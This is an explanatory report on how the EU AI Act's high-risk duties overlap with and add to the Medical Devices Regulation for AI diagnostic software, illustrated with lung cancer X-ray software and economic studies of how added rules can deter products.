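# AI rules on top of product-safety law: when extra requirements reduce safety

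## The question, and the two sets of rules

In the European Union, software that flags suspected lung cancer on chest X-rays has to satisfy two laws. It is a medical device, so it falls under the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 (MDR), which covers everything from sticking plasters to pacemakers. It is also an AI system, so it falls under the AI Act of 2024, whose strictest duties short of a ban will apply to software of this kind from 2 August 2028. The MDR is a sectoral safety law: it sets safety requirements for one class of product. The AI Act contains horizontal AI rules, which apply to AI systems in every sector. (A sister regulation to the MDR, the IVDR, covers in vitro diagnostic devices, meaning tests on samples from the body.)

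The argument for the second layer is that the first leaves a gap. The MDR and IVDR address the risks of medical software but do not explicitly address those specific to AI, according to non-binding questions and answers from the MDCG (2025), the group in which the member states' device authorities coordinate. For example, a model trained on images of one kind of patient may miss tumours in another. But the second layer may not make patients safer. Firms may respond by pulling a product from the market, continuing to sell an old one, or staying outside the rules altogether, and patients could then lose more than they gain.

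Many of the firms that have to react are small. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a plan to simplify the MDR and IVDR, reports more than 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe. About 90% are small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs, with fewer than 250 employees), and most of those have fewer than 50.

### How EU product-safety law works

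The EU regulates most products through a common template called the New Legislative Framework, which leaves much of the work to manufacturers and independent inspectors. Unlike a new medicine, the X-ray software is not examined and licensed by a public agency.

The law itself states only what a product must achieve, in general terms known as essential requirements. A device, for example, must be safe and perform as its manufacturer intends. The technical detail is in harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Manufacturers don't have to follow these standards, but if they do, their products are legally presumed to meet the requirements the standards cover. Otherwise, they have to demonstrate compliance without that presumption. Late standards therefore make compliance more expensive. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital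 Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties (the AI Omnibus for short), gives the delay in preparing standards as one reason why the burden of compliance was heavier than expected.

Before a product can be sold, it must undergo a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer does this alone for low-risk products, but for riskier ones it must bring in a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task. Notified bodies charge fees, and many are private companies. Once the assessment is complete, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE marking on the product and may sell it throughout the EU.

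The CE marking is the manufacturer's own statement of conformity, though people often take it for a government seal of approval. The AI Act likewise defines it as a marking by which the provider "indicates" conformity, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. National market surveillance authorities can step in after a product is sold. Before the sale, for anything beyond the lowest risk, much depends on how careful the notified bodies are and how many of them there are.

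### The Medical Devices Regulation

The MDR and IVDR replaced three directives from the 1990s that had failed publicly. In the best-known failure, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, spent several years using industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone its notified body had approved. This harmed thousands of women around the world, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025). Some metal-on-metal hip replacements and surgical meshes for pelvic conditions had also proved unsafe, and by late 2011 the press and politicians were attacking the whole framework.

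These cases involved different failures. PIP departed from an approved product, and someone had to inspect the factory to discover that, because clinical research on the approved version could not have exposed it. The hips and meshes were closer to a failure of evidence, since they reached patients before anyone knew enough about how they behaved in the body. The European Commission draws several lessons from the scandals: too little clinical data for some devices, too little scientific expertise in the process, weak oversight of notified bodies, patchy reporting by manufacturers after sale, and poor coordination between member states. The MDR tries to address all of these problems at once. "Stricter device law" therefore combines several measures, some of which may prevent far more harm than others for the same cost.

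The MDR sorts medical devices into four risk classes: class I (low risk), IIa (low to medium), IIb (medium to high) and III (high). A device's class depends on its intended purpose and inherent risks, and determines whether the manufacturer needs a notified body. Software has its own rule, Rule 11, based on what could happen if a doctor acts on wrong information. The table shows this rule and its consequences for certification and for the AI Act.

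| MDR class | Software that belongs in it under Rule 11 | Notified body needed? | High-risk under the AI Act, if it is an AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Software that fits none of the descriptions below | Generally no (yes for sterile, measuring and reusable surgical devices) | Generally no (yes for the same exceptions) |
| IIa | Informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment, or monitors bodily processes | Yes | Yes |
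| IIb | Informs decisions that may cause serious deterioration or surgery, or monitors vital signs where a change could mean immediate danger | Yes | Yes |
| III | Informs decisions that may cause death or irreversible deterioration | Yes | Yes |

The lung cancer software informs a diagnosis, so it belongs at least in class IIa and may well belong higher. The European Commission's 2019 guidance on medical software places a program that analyses skin images for melanoma in class III, and a missed lung tumour can also kill. A manufacturer might argue for a lower class if a radiologist reads every image anyway and the software only prompts a second look. A notified body has to be involved either way.

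The MDR also requires manufacturers to gather more and better clinical evidence than the directives did. According to the MDCG, the data must be robust, come from well-designed studies and represent the intended use of the device. For the X-ray software, the evidence must therefore come from patients like those whose images it will read.

The reform was so disruptive because the new requirements applied to existing devices as well as new ones. An implant with a valid certificate under the old directives needed a fresh assessment and a new certificate, even if its design had not changed and nobody had reported a problem with it. The MDR took effect on 26 May 2021, with a transitional period for legacy devices, meaning those with a certificate or a declaration of compliance under the old directives. After several extensions, manufacturers may sell them until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending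 on the risk class and certain conditions.

### How the AI Act makes a device high-risk

A high-risk AI system is one that is subject to the AI Act's strictest duties short of a ban. For AI in products, the test is in Article 6(1), and it has two conditions, both of which must hold:

1. The AI system is itself a product under one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or it is meant to be a safety component of such a product.
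2. That product needs a third-party conformity assessment under the listed law.

The X-ray software meets the first condition because it is itself a medical device and the MDR is on the list. It meets the second because devices in class IIa and above need a notified body.

AI inside a larger machine meets the first condition if it is a safety component, meaning that it serves to prevent or reduce danger, or that its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrates this with household gas appliances. An AI system that optimises combustion to save energy counts as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. One that only adjusts heating schedules to a family's habits does not, because the worst outcome is a cold room or a higher bill.

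The AI Act thus bases its risk classification on the sectoral law and does not change the device's MDR class. The classification is coarse, because a class IIa device, which counts as low to medium risk under the MDR, becomes a high-risk AI system just as a class III device does. Whether a product needs a notified body under the MDR also largely determines whether the AI Act's heavy duties apply. A manufacturer whose device is on the border between class I and class IIa therefore has reason to prefer class I, both to avoid the notified body and because the AI Act's heavy duties are then unlikely to apply.

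Annex I has two sections. Section A contains the MDR and IVDR, along with the laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment and several other products. Makers of high-risk AI systems under these laws must meet the AI Act's duties directly, in addition to the sectoral ones. Section B contains the laws on cars, aircraft, trains and ships, among others. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the sectoral law, so the manufacturer has one set of rules to follow. The AI Omnibus moved machinery to Section B. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, a German body concerned with occupational safety and standards, describes this amendment as long contentious. The Commission has also proposed to amend the list in connection with medical devices.

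For AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), the main duties apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act provided. A few devices may also qualify as high-risk under a list of sensitive uses, such as emotion recognition, for which the duties apply from 2 December 2027. So nobody can yet observe the combined effect of device law and the AI Act. The closest comparison is the MDR transition, which involved the same sector, many of the same firms and the same kind of notified bodies, and produced years of surveys and certification records. It is only a proxy, because the MDR raised the requirements for devices of every kind, while the AI Act will add duties only for those that contain AI.

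### What would count as backfire

A safety rule backfires if total harm to patients or users is higher with the rule (H₁) than it would have been without it (H₀), that is, if H₁ > H₀.

An example with invented numbers shows how to work out a rule's net effect on safety. Suppose the AI Act leads makers of X-ray software to test their products on a wider range of patients, and the improvements prevent 30 late cancer diagnoses a year. Suppose also that one supplier finds the new duties too expensive and leaves the EU. The hospitals it served go back to reading X-rays without software and miss 40 cancers a year that the software would have caught in time. The rule has then backfired, because it causes ten more late diagnoses a year than it prevents. If the hospitals missed only 20, the rule would prevent ten more than it caused, even though a supplier left and some patients were worse off.

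H₀ is hard to estimate because nobody observes it. It can't be estimated by comparing reported incidents before and after a reform, since reports may rise only because manufacturers have to report more incidents, or fall because fewer devices are in use. The right baseline also depends on which law is being assessed. For the AI Act, it is X-ray software under the MDR alone, which is already fairly strict. For the MDR, it is the old directives, along with any further scandals they would have let through.

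Critics of the AI Act often make weaker claims than this, such as that the rules are costly. The law firm Taylor Wessing, writing before the postponement, warned device makers of more notified-body fees, documentation and delay, and called the added burden "arguably unnecessary" given the scrutiny that device law already provides. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains of overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk AI systems, and holds that the AI Omnibus merely bought time. All of these criticisms could be true of a rule that saves lives. If the duties are redundant, they waste money, but the waste harms patients only if it changes which devices they get.

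Another common claim is that the rules slow innovation. This is closer to showing that they reduce safety, since a patient can die because a device arrives two years late. But the rules reduce safety overall only if the delay does more harm than they prevent, and some of the delayed products won't work.

In its proposal to simplify the MDR, the European Commission goes some way towards the stronger claim. It writes that overly onerous requirements may lead manufacturers, especially SMEs, to stop supplying devices or delay new ones, which could harm patient care, and that the current weaknesses already have a negative effect on patient safety. It also reports that patients are benefiting from the MDR and IVDR through safer devices and more transparency. The rules can harm patients in one way and still benefit them overall, so the Commission's statements fall short of saying that the MDR has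 backfired.

The rules could backfire only through what firms do, and critics fear three responses. The most visible is withdrawal, when a manufacturer stops supplying a device to the EU market. Whether this harms patients depends on the reason. If a firm drops its X-ray software because it cannot show that the software finds tumours, the rule has worked as intended. But if the software works well and the firm drops it because sales in a small market don't cover the cost of certification, patients lose a useful tool.

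Firms may also keep selling older products instead of better ones. The AI Act's duties apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a manufacturer might put off an improvement to avoid them. The strength of that incentive depends on how "placing on the market" is interpreted. Taylor Wessing reads the phrase as referring to each individual device. On that reading, keeping an old design would exempt only the units sold before the start date, and any sold later would have to comply.

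The third response, noncompliance, is the hardest to observe. A firm may sell software without the certificate it needs, or describe a diagnostic tool as a lower-risk product so that it falls into class I. Some ways around the rules are legal. A hospital that builds its own X-ray model for use on its own patients does not need a notified body if it meets conditions set by the MDR. According to the MDCG, such an in-house device also does not meet the Article 6(1) test for a high-risk AI system.

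## What the AI Act adds to medical device law

Whether the AI Act makes medical software safer depends first on how many of the Act's requirements the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) already imposes. The most detailed official comparison is a set of questions and answers from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), dated June 2025. The AI Board, where the member states coordinate on the AI Act, also endorsed it. The document predates the AI Omnibus, so some of its dates and answers no longer hold.

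The table compares the two laws on eleven duties of a company that makes high-risk medical software. The AI Act articles come from the amended text, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it. "Partly" means the MDR covers the subject but lacks something the AI Act requires.

| Duty | MDR | AI Act | Already required by the MDR? | Main addition in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Article 10, Annex I | Article 9 | Partly | Risks to fundamental rights |
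| Data governance and bias | Article 61, Annexes II and XIV | Article 10 | Partly | Explicit quality rules for training data |
| Technical documentation | Annexes II and III | Article 11, Annex IV | Partly | Records on data and model development |
| Logging | No explicit duty | Articles 12 and 19 | New | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
| Information for users | Annex I, section 23 | Article 13 | Partly | Accuracy figures, where appropriate by patient group |
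| Human oversight | Annex I (safe design, use errors) | Article 14 | Partly | Explicit means to override the system and resist over-reliance |
| Accuracy and cybersecurity | Annex I, section 17 | Article 15 | Partly | Defences against attacks on data and models |
| Quality management | Article 10 | Article 17 | Partly | Procedures for managing data |
| Monitoring after sale | Article 83 | Article 72 | Partly | Interactions with other AI systems |
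| Incident reporting | Article 87 | Article 73 | Partly | Breaches of fundamental rights |
| Registration | Articles 29 and 31 | Article 49 | Yes | Usually nothing |

Nine of the eleven duties overlap in part, but the size of the addition varies a lot.

### Where the AI Act mostly repeats device law

A quality management system is a firm's set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. The MDR requires one, and the notified body audits it. Article 17 of the AI Act lists thirteen elements of such a system. A device maker will already have most of them, including a compliance strategy, design controls, test procedures and incident reporting. The main addition is data management, which covers how the firm collects, labels, filters and stores the data used to develop its model.

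Technical documentation is the file in which a manufacturer explains how a product works and shows that it is safe. For software, the MDR already requires this file to cover the architecture, data processing and risk management. The AI Act also requires details of how the manufacturer chose and checked its data, how the model performed in tests and what computing resources were used to develop it.

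Both laws require the manufacturer to collect and analyse data on how the product performs after sale. The MDCG identifies one major change, which is that the AI Act also requires the manufacturer to monitor interactions with other AI systems where relevant. For instance, flags from the lung cancer software might feed into another program that decides which patients a hospital sees first, and an error could spread from one to the other.

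The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes death and serious harm to health, which device makers already have to report under the MDR. To avoid duplicate reports, Article 73(10) limits what manufacturers of medical devices must report under the AI Act to incidents that breach EU law protecting fundamental rights, such as the law against discrimination.

Two other duties in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) do not normally apply to the X-ray software, because they cover only the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Article 49 requires registration, and Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they start using it. A public hospital can therefore introduce the software without such an assessment.

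### Where the AI Act goes further

The largest addition concerns data. The MDR concentrates on clinical data, meaning evidence of how the device performs in patients. Article 10 of the AI Act covers the training set the model learns from, the validation set developers use to tune it, and the testing set they keep aside to measure the finished product. All three must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and they must take account of the place and setting in which the system will operate. The manufacturer must also look for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, correct them, and identify gaps in the data.

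This addition is smaller in practice than it looks, because the MDCG interprets the MDR as already requiring part of it. The MDCG says training data must be representative of the intended patients, citing the MDR's annex on technical documentation, and expects the data to reflect patients' age, sex, ethnicity, location and medical condition. Deriving one of the main AI-specific safeguards from the MDR is in some tension with the guidance's introduction, which says the MDR does not address AI-specific risks.

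The AI Omnibus also adds Article 4a, which lets manufacturers process data on patients' ethnicity if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. This permission may matter more than some of the duties. A firm needs to know patients' ethnicity to find out whether its software works less well for one ethnic group, and data protection law restricts the use of such information. The firm must delete the information once it has corrected the bias.

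Logging is the only entirely new duty in the table. The MDR requires devices to be traceable through the supply chain, so that a hospital can find a faulty batch of implants. Article 12 of the AI Act requires the software to record events while it runs, which helps investigators reconstruct what it did. The manufacturer and the hospital must each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is probably too short for lung cancer software, because a tumour that the software missed may not be found for a year or more. By then, a hospital that kept its logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the record.

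The MDR already requires clear instructions for users on a device's purpose, operation and limitations. Article 13 of the AI Act is more specific. The instructions must state the accuracy the hospital can expect, any known circumstances that could reduce it and, "when appropriate", how the system performs for particular groups. A hospital in a region with many former miners could then check whether the X-ray software is accurate for patients with dust-damaged lungs before buying it.

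Article 14 requires human oversight, which means that people must be able to understand the system's output, disregard it and stop the system safely. The manufacturer must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. The MDR covers some of this indirectly by requiring manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use. A general rule about oversight needs adapting to medicine. For example, the MDCG says that the software of a highly autonomous surgical robot should not allow a human to intervene at a critical point if that would endanger the patient. Article 14 allows for this because oversight measures must be proportionate and a stop function must bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

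Article 15 requires protection against attacks specific to AI. An attacker might corrupt the training data (data poisoning), or change an X-ray in a way that a radiologist would not notice but that stops the software from detecting the tumour (an adversarial example). Device law already requires manufacturers to protect software against unauthorised access and to follow the state of the art, so a competent notified body might ask about these attacks anyway. Makers of many other digital products can meet Article 15 by complying with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Makers of medical devices cannot, because that law does not cover their products.

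The table leaves out one group of duties because they fall on hospitals rather than manufacturers. Under Article 26, a hospital using the X-ray software must:

- follow the instructions and assign competent, trained people to oversee the system;
- make sure that the images it feeds in are suitable, so far as it controls them;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and alert the manufacturer and the authorities if it may present a risk;
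- tell staff and their representatives before introducing it at work.

The MDR mainly regulates manufacturers and the firms that import and distribute their products. The AI Act adds duties for hospitals that use high-risk AI systems. Good software can be dangerous when used poorly, so these duties may improve safety more than another section in the manufacturer's file would, but only if hospitals have time to carry them out.

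### One file and one assessment

The AI Act contains several clauses meant to stop manufacturers from doing the same work twice. The central one, Article 8(2), lets them integrate the AI Act's testing, reporting and documentation into what they already do under the MDR. Similar clauses apply to risk management (Article 9(10)) and quality management (Article 17(3)). Article 11(2) requires a single technical file covering both laws.

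These clauses reduce duplicate paperwork but not the work a manufacturer must do. It can describe its bias checks in the existing risk file, but it still has to carry them out. Small firms may use a simplified form for the AI Act's part of the documentation, and notified bodies must accept it, but the form doesn't shorten the part the MDR requires. By 1 August 2027, a year before the AI Act's duties apply, the Commission must publish guidelines on how to combine them with the MDR's.

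Article 8(2) lets manufacturers combine the paperwork for the two laws, and Article 43(3) combines the inspections. A maker of medical software follows the MDR's conformity assessment procedure, and the AI Act's requirements become part of it, so the same notified body can examine both in one assessment. The notified body also gains powers designed for AI, which Annex VII of the Act describes. It can have full access to the training, validation and testing data where its work requires it. If the manufacturer's tests don't satisfy it, it must run suitable tests itself. As a last resort, it can examine the model and its parameters. If the training data fail to meet the requirements, the manufacturer has to retrain the model before applying again.

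How often notified bodies will look that closely is less certain. Under the MDR, they read the full technical files of only a sample of class IIa and IIb devices before issuing certificates. The sample includes at least one device from each category in class IIa and at least one from each narrower group in class IIb. The MDCG confirms that the same sampling rules apply to the AI part of the assessment. If the X-ray software is in class IIa, its manufacturer might obtain a certificate after the notified body has examined the file of a different product in the same category. If the software is in class III, the notified body would assess its own file. So notified bodies will not scrutinize all these devices equally, even though the AI Act treats them all as high-risk.

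The single assessment also depends on the notified body's status. Under the amended Article 43(3), existing device bodies may assess AI if the authorities have already checked their independence and competence against certain criteria in the AI Act. These bodies must then apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The designation specifies which products and technologies a body may assess, so the X-ray software needs a body designated for both medical devices and AI that processes images. A manufacturer whose usual notified body lacks that designation may have to find another.

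### Where the two laws fit badly

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, much as device law does, but it counts more kinds of harm. The MDR covers the health and safety of patients, users and others, and the AI Act adds fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. Suppose the X-ray software finds 95% of tumours in one ethnic group and 88% in another, while radiologists working alone find 80% in both. Patients in both groups are better off with the software, so a manufacturer could argue under the MDR that its benefits outweigh its risks. The AI Act would also require the manufacturer to examine whether the difference between the groups amounts to discrimination and, if so, to address it.

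The two laws also differ on when a remaining risk is acceptable. Under device law, manufacturers weigh risks against medical benefits. Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but does not mention benefits. For risks to health, a manufacturer can presumably apply its usual reasoning. For a risk to privacy or equal treatment, neither law specifies how much medical benefit would justify it, and notified bodies for devices have little experience with such questions.

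Some of the friction comes only from vocabulary, but it still creates work. The company that the MDR calls a manufacturer is a "provider" in the AI Act. The hospital is a "deployer", while the MDR's "user" is the radiologist or patient who handles the device, so a manufacturer needs to write instructions for an institution as well as for a person. "Validation" also has two meanings. In device law it usually means showing that a finished product does its job, but the AI Act's validation data are used to tune a model before the final test. A firm that presented its tuning results as proof of performance would overstate how well the software works.

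A hospital that substantially modifies the X-ray software, for example by retraining it on its own images, may become the provider under Article 25 of the AI Act and take over the manufacturer's duties. The original manufacturer then has to cooperate with the hospital, for instance by handing over technical documentation and explaining the software's known weaknesses.

Software updates cause a more serious problem, because each law has its own test for when a change needs approval:

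- Under Annex IX of the MDR, the maker of a class III device needs its notified body's approval for changes that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use.
- Under Articles 3(23) and 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

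The MDR and AI Act tests for software changes can give different results. If the manufacturer retrains its model to find smaller tumours, the change needs approval under the MDR because it affects clinical performance, but the software may meet every requirement of the AI Act. If an update breaks the logging function, diagnoses stay the same, so the MDR test may not apply, yet the software no longer complies with the AI Act. In 2025 the MDCG put off deciding how to align the tests until the Commission had issued guidelines on substantial modification.

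The AI Act may make some updates easier. A manufacturer can describe planned changes in its original application, such as retraining within stated limits on accuracy. If the notified body accepts the plan, those changes do not count as substantial modifications under the AI Act. For systems that keep learning after sale, the MDCG concludes that these planned changes should not count as changes to the certified device under the MDR either, which could reduce the work the MDR requires. The MDCG's guidance is not binding, so a cautious notified body might disagree.

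Software already on sale when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. This exemption is broader than Taylor Wessing and the MDCG had assumed. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble to the AI Omnibus that once a firm has lawfully sold one unit, it may keep selling the same type and model as long as the design stays unchanged.

### The X-ray software under both laws

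Suppose a manufacturer plans to launch its lung cancer software in the EU for the first time in late 2028. It first extends its quality management system to cover data, then gathers X-rays to train the model. The AI Act requires it to ask where the images came from, who labelled them, which patients they leave out and whether those gaps could lead to missed tumours. If the images come from three university hospitals with modern scanners, the firm has to consider how the model will perform in a small clinic with an old scanner.

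Next, the firm assesses the risks, most of which already belong in its MDR risk file, such as missed tumours, false alarms and misleading displays. It adds fundamental rights risks to the file, builds automatic logging into the software, and designs the screen so that radiologists form their own view of an image instead of just confirming the software's flag. It also has to meet EU accessibility requirements so that, for example, a radiologist with impaired vision can use the program.

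The manufacturer then has to show that the software works in patients. If it does this through a clinical investigation under the MDR, the MDCG says the study also counts as testing in real-world conditions under the AI Act. The results go into one technical file, which the notified body assesses under both laws. The manufacturer signs a single declaration of conformity and affixes one CE marking.

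After launch, the manufacturer runs one monitoring plan. But it has to decide whether each incident involves harm to health, a breach of fundamental rights or both, because the reports may go to different authorities. It also has to check every significant update against both laws' tests for changes.

| How the work is divided | Tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Once, for both laws | Quality management system; risk management process; technical file; instructions for use; notified-body assessment; declaration and CE marking; monitoring plan | 7 |
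| Twice, under separate tests | Deciding whether an update needs approval; deciding which incidents to report, and to whom | 2 |
| Only the AI Act spells it out | Governance of training data; automatic logs; risks to fundamental rights; accessibility; measures against over-reliance; interactions with other AI systems | 6 |

The exact numbers depend on how finely one divides the work, and they don't reflect how long each task takes. Checking thousands of training images may take far longer than all the incident decisions in a year. The tasks in the first row also grow, because the single technical file becomes longer and the notified body has more to read. Still, by this count, repetition is rare, and most of the extra burden comes from new work and additions to existing work.

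Three of the six tasks in the last row, those on logs, fundamental rights and accessibility, have no real counterpart in the MDR. A careful manufacturer might have done much of the other three without the AI Act. Over-reliance is a foreseeable error in use, the MDR already covers unwanted interactions between software and its IT environment, and a firm that ignored its training data would struggle to produce a model that passed a good clinical study.

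### Are the added duties duplicates?

Article 43(3) of the AI Act makes the AI requirements part of the existing assessment, so many device makers are wrong to object that the Act creates a second pathway to market. Their objection that it adds no meaningful safety check is harder to dismiss, as the example of the X-ray software shows.

Imagine a test set with 200 confirmed lung cancers, 20 of them in patients whose lungs are scarred from old tuberculosis. All the numbers here are invented. The software finds 171 of the 180 cancers in patients without scars (95%) but only 12 of the 20 in patients with them (60%). Overall it finds

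(171 + 12) / 200 = 91.5%,

which is enough to pass if the manufacturer has set a target of 90%. The overall figure conceals a serious weakness. With only 20 cases the 60% is itself uncertain, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%, but even the top of that range is well below the result for other patients.

A good notified body could discover this fault under the MDR alone. Because the clinical data have to represent the intended patients, the body could ask for results by medical condition and, if they were poor, refuse a certificate or require a warning. The AI Act would then add little except paperwork. But if the manufacturer reported only the overall figure and nobody asked for more, the software would reach hospitals with the fault.

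The AI Act gives the manufacturer more chances to notice the problem. When it examines its training data under Article 10, it should see how few scarred lungs they contain. When it writes the instructions under Article 13, it has to consider whether to report accuracy separately for patients with scarred lungs, though the Act requires this only "when appropriate", which leaves room for judgement. The notified body can also demand the data and test the software itself, but it may not have sampled this product. The problem could therefore still be missed, but these requirements make it harder to overlook and give a reviewer who suspects it a clearer legal basis for insisting on an answer.

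The industry's objection is therefore strongest for quality management, general documentation and most monitoring, where the MDR already requires nearly everything the AI Act does. It is weakest for logs and the hospital's duties, which device law barely covers. For training data, it depends on whether notified bodies already routinely demand results by patient group, and the wording of the two laws cannot settle that. If they do, the AI Act mostly puts existing good practice into law, but if not, it could prevent real harm.

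The opposing claim, that device law leaves AI-specific gaps, has a similar weakness. Device law lacks explicit rules for some AI risks, but its general duties can cover them without naming them. A notified body can reject software that is easy to fool even if the MDR doesn't mention adversarial examples. In the preamble to the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council list bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, attacks and a lack of transparency as risks that the AI Act addresses "without duplicating" sectoral law. But they also accept in the preamble that sectoral laws may sometimes protect people just as well as the AI Act, and that duplication is then possible.

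A new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that specify which AI Act duties may be limited because a law such as the MDR gives equivalent or higher protection. Any such limit must not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection. Quality management looks like an obvious candidate, while logging looks like a poor one because the MDR has nothing equivalent. Duties that protect fundamental rights will be hard to limit on the basis of a law about health and safety. The power doesn't cover monitoring after sale or incident reporting, even though they are among the duties that overlap most with device law.

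## How an added safety rule can reduce safety

Even a duty that catches real faults, such as checking how software performs on scarred lungs, takes the manufacturer time and money. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how firms respond to such costs, mostly using American data on medicines, cars and power plants. Much of this work measures costs or emissions rather than patients' health, so its numbers don't carry over to medical software, though the mechanisms may well apply.

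### Products that never reach the market

Until 1962, a firm that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only that the drug was safe. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in many countries, and Congress began to require proof that new drugs were effective as well. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published an estimate of how the effectiveness requirement had affected the supply of drugs.

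Peltzman used the growth in demand for medicines to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports the estimated effect as a drop from 41 new drugs a year to 16. This drop was not necessarily a loss, because Congress wanted to keep useless drugs off the market. But if doctors had been falling for exaggerated claims, demand for a new drug should have dropped as they gained experience with it. Peltzman compared demand shortly after launch with demand four years later and found little difference.

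Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 account of how officials received this work, gives the annual figures. Consumers gained about $100 million from buying fewer ineffective drugs. They lost $300–400 million because they had fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because weaker competition raised prices. Peltzman likened the net loss to a tax of 5–10% on drug purchases.

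These figures measure value to consumers, not deaths or injuries. Peltzman also compared the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major medical advances, but Seidman calls that analysis "highly speculative". Peltzman's safest conclusion was that the law had so far neither brought significant safety benefits nor held back any extraordinary advance, so this classic study did not find that the law had reduced safety.

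At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson objected that sales are weak evidence of a drug's medical worth, because doctors often prescribe badly. If doctors don't learn from experience, steady demand for a drug is no evidence that it works, which is a serious problem for Peltzman's method. Waxman, a member of Congress who wrote several laws on drugs and food, defends requiring proof before approval, arguing that acting against misleading claims after sale cannot protect people from unsafe and ineffective products.

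Another weakness is that Peltzman attributed the entire decline to the law. Thalidomide might have made firms and doctors more cautious anyway, and the easiest discoveries might already have been made. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had similar firms but looser rules. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They estimated that regulation had multiplied the cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounted for more than a third of the total increase. Regulation therefore had a large effect, but much of the decline had other causes.

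Neither study identified which useful drugs patients were missing. The pharmacologist William Wardell tried to identify them by comparing the drugs on sale in Britain and the United States, and concluded that American patients had lost more than they gained. One example in the debate was practolol, a heart drug that some patients with asthma could take when they could not tolerate the American alternative. Its absence from the American market could look like a clear loss until evidence emerged that it damaged some patients' eyes. Its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s.

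### How many units a device has to sell

A manufacturer deciding whether to sell a device in the EU can compare the cost of certification with the income it expects. Suppose a firm sells its lung cancer software as a yearly licence for each X-ray machine and earns 500 euros on each licence before certification costs. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Certification under the MDR costs 100,000 euros at the start and 30,000 a year after that, so over five years it costs

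100,000 + 5 × 30,000 = 250,000 euros.

The firm needs to sell 100 licences a year, or 500 over the five years, to cover this cost. If the AI Act adds 60,000 euros at the start and 10,000 a year, the five-year cost rises to 360,000 euros and the firm needs to sell 144 licences a year. The table shows the firm's profit or loss at different levels of sales.

| Licences sold per year | Five-year result under the MDR alone | Five-year result with the AI Act as well |
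|---|---|---|
| 90 | −25,000 euros | −135,000 euros |
| 120 | +50,000 euros | −60,000 euros |
| 150 | +125,000 euros | +15,000 euros |
| 1,000 | +2,250,000 euros | +2,140,000 euros |

Only products that would sell between 100 and 143 licences a year become unprofitable, so the number of products lost depends on how many fall in that range. A firm selling 120 licences could stay in business by earning 600 euros on each instead of 500, if hospitals were willing to pay more.

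The threshold is lower for software that already has an MDR certificate, because the firm cannot recover the first 100,000 euros it spent and only has to cover its future costs. Ignoring certificate renewal, those costs over the next five years are 150,000 euros under the MDR alone, or 60 licences a year, and 260,000 euros with the AI layer, or 104 licences a year. A rule can therefore deter a new product while an equally popular old one stays on sale. The MDR was harsher on existing devices in this respect, because their makers faced the initial cost again.

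Certification costs depend little on sales, so the cost per sale is highest for products with few buyers. In this example, the AI layer costs an average of 22,000 euros a year. That is 220 euros per licence for a firm that sells 100 a year, and 2.20 euros for one that sells 10,000. A large firm can also spread some costs across its products. If 40,000 of the initial 60,000 euros goes on procedures for managing data, a company with ten AI products pays 4,000 euros for each, while a start-up with one product pays the full amount. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational firms after American drug rules tightened.

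Makers of devices for rare diseases also can't find more buyers. If only 80 hospitals in Europe treat a condition and each needs one licence, marketing can't raise sales to 144. The firm could charge more, and hospitals might pay if they had no alternative. Otherwise, it has to sell at a loss or leave the market. Seidman noted that makers of drugs for rare diseases may likewise be unable to recover the cost of approval.

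### When breaking the rule is cheaper

The calculation so far assumes that firms either comply or leave, but some may stay and break the rules. W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser examined this possibility in 1979 and concluded that an agency that can't enforce a standard fully should usually choose a less strict one.

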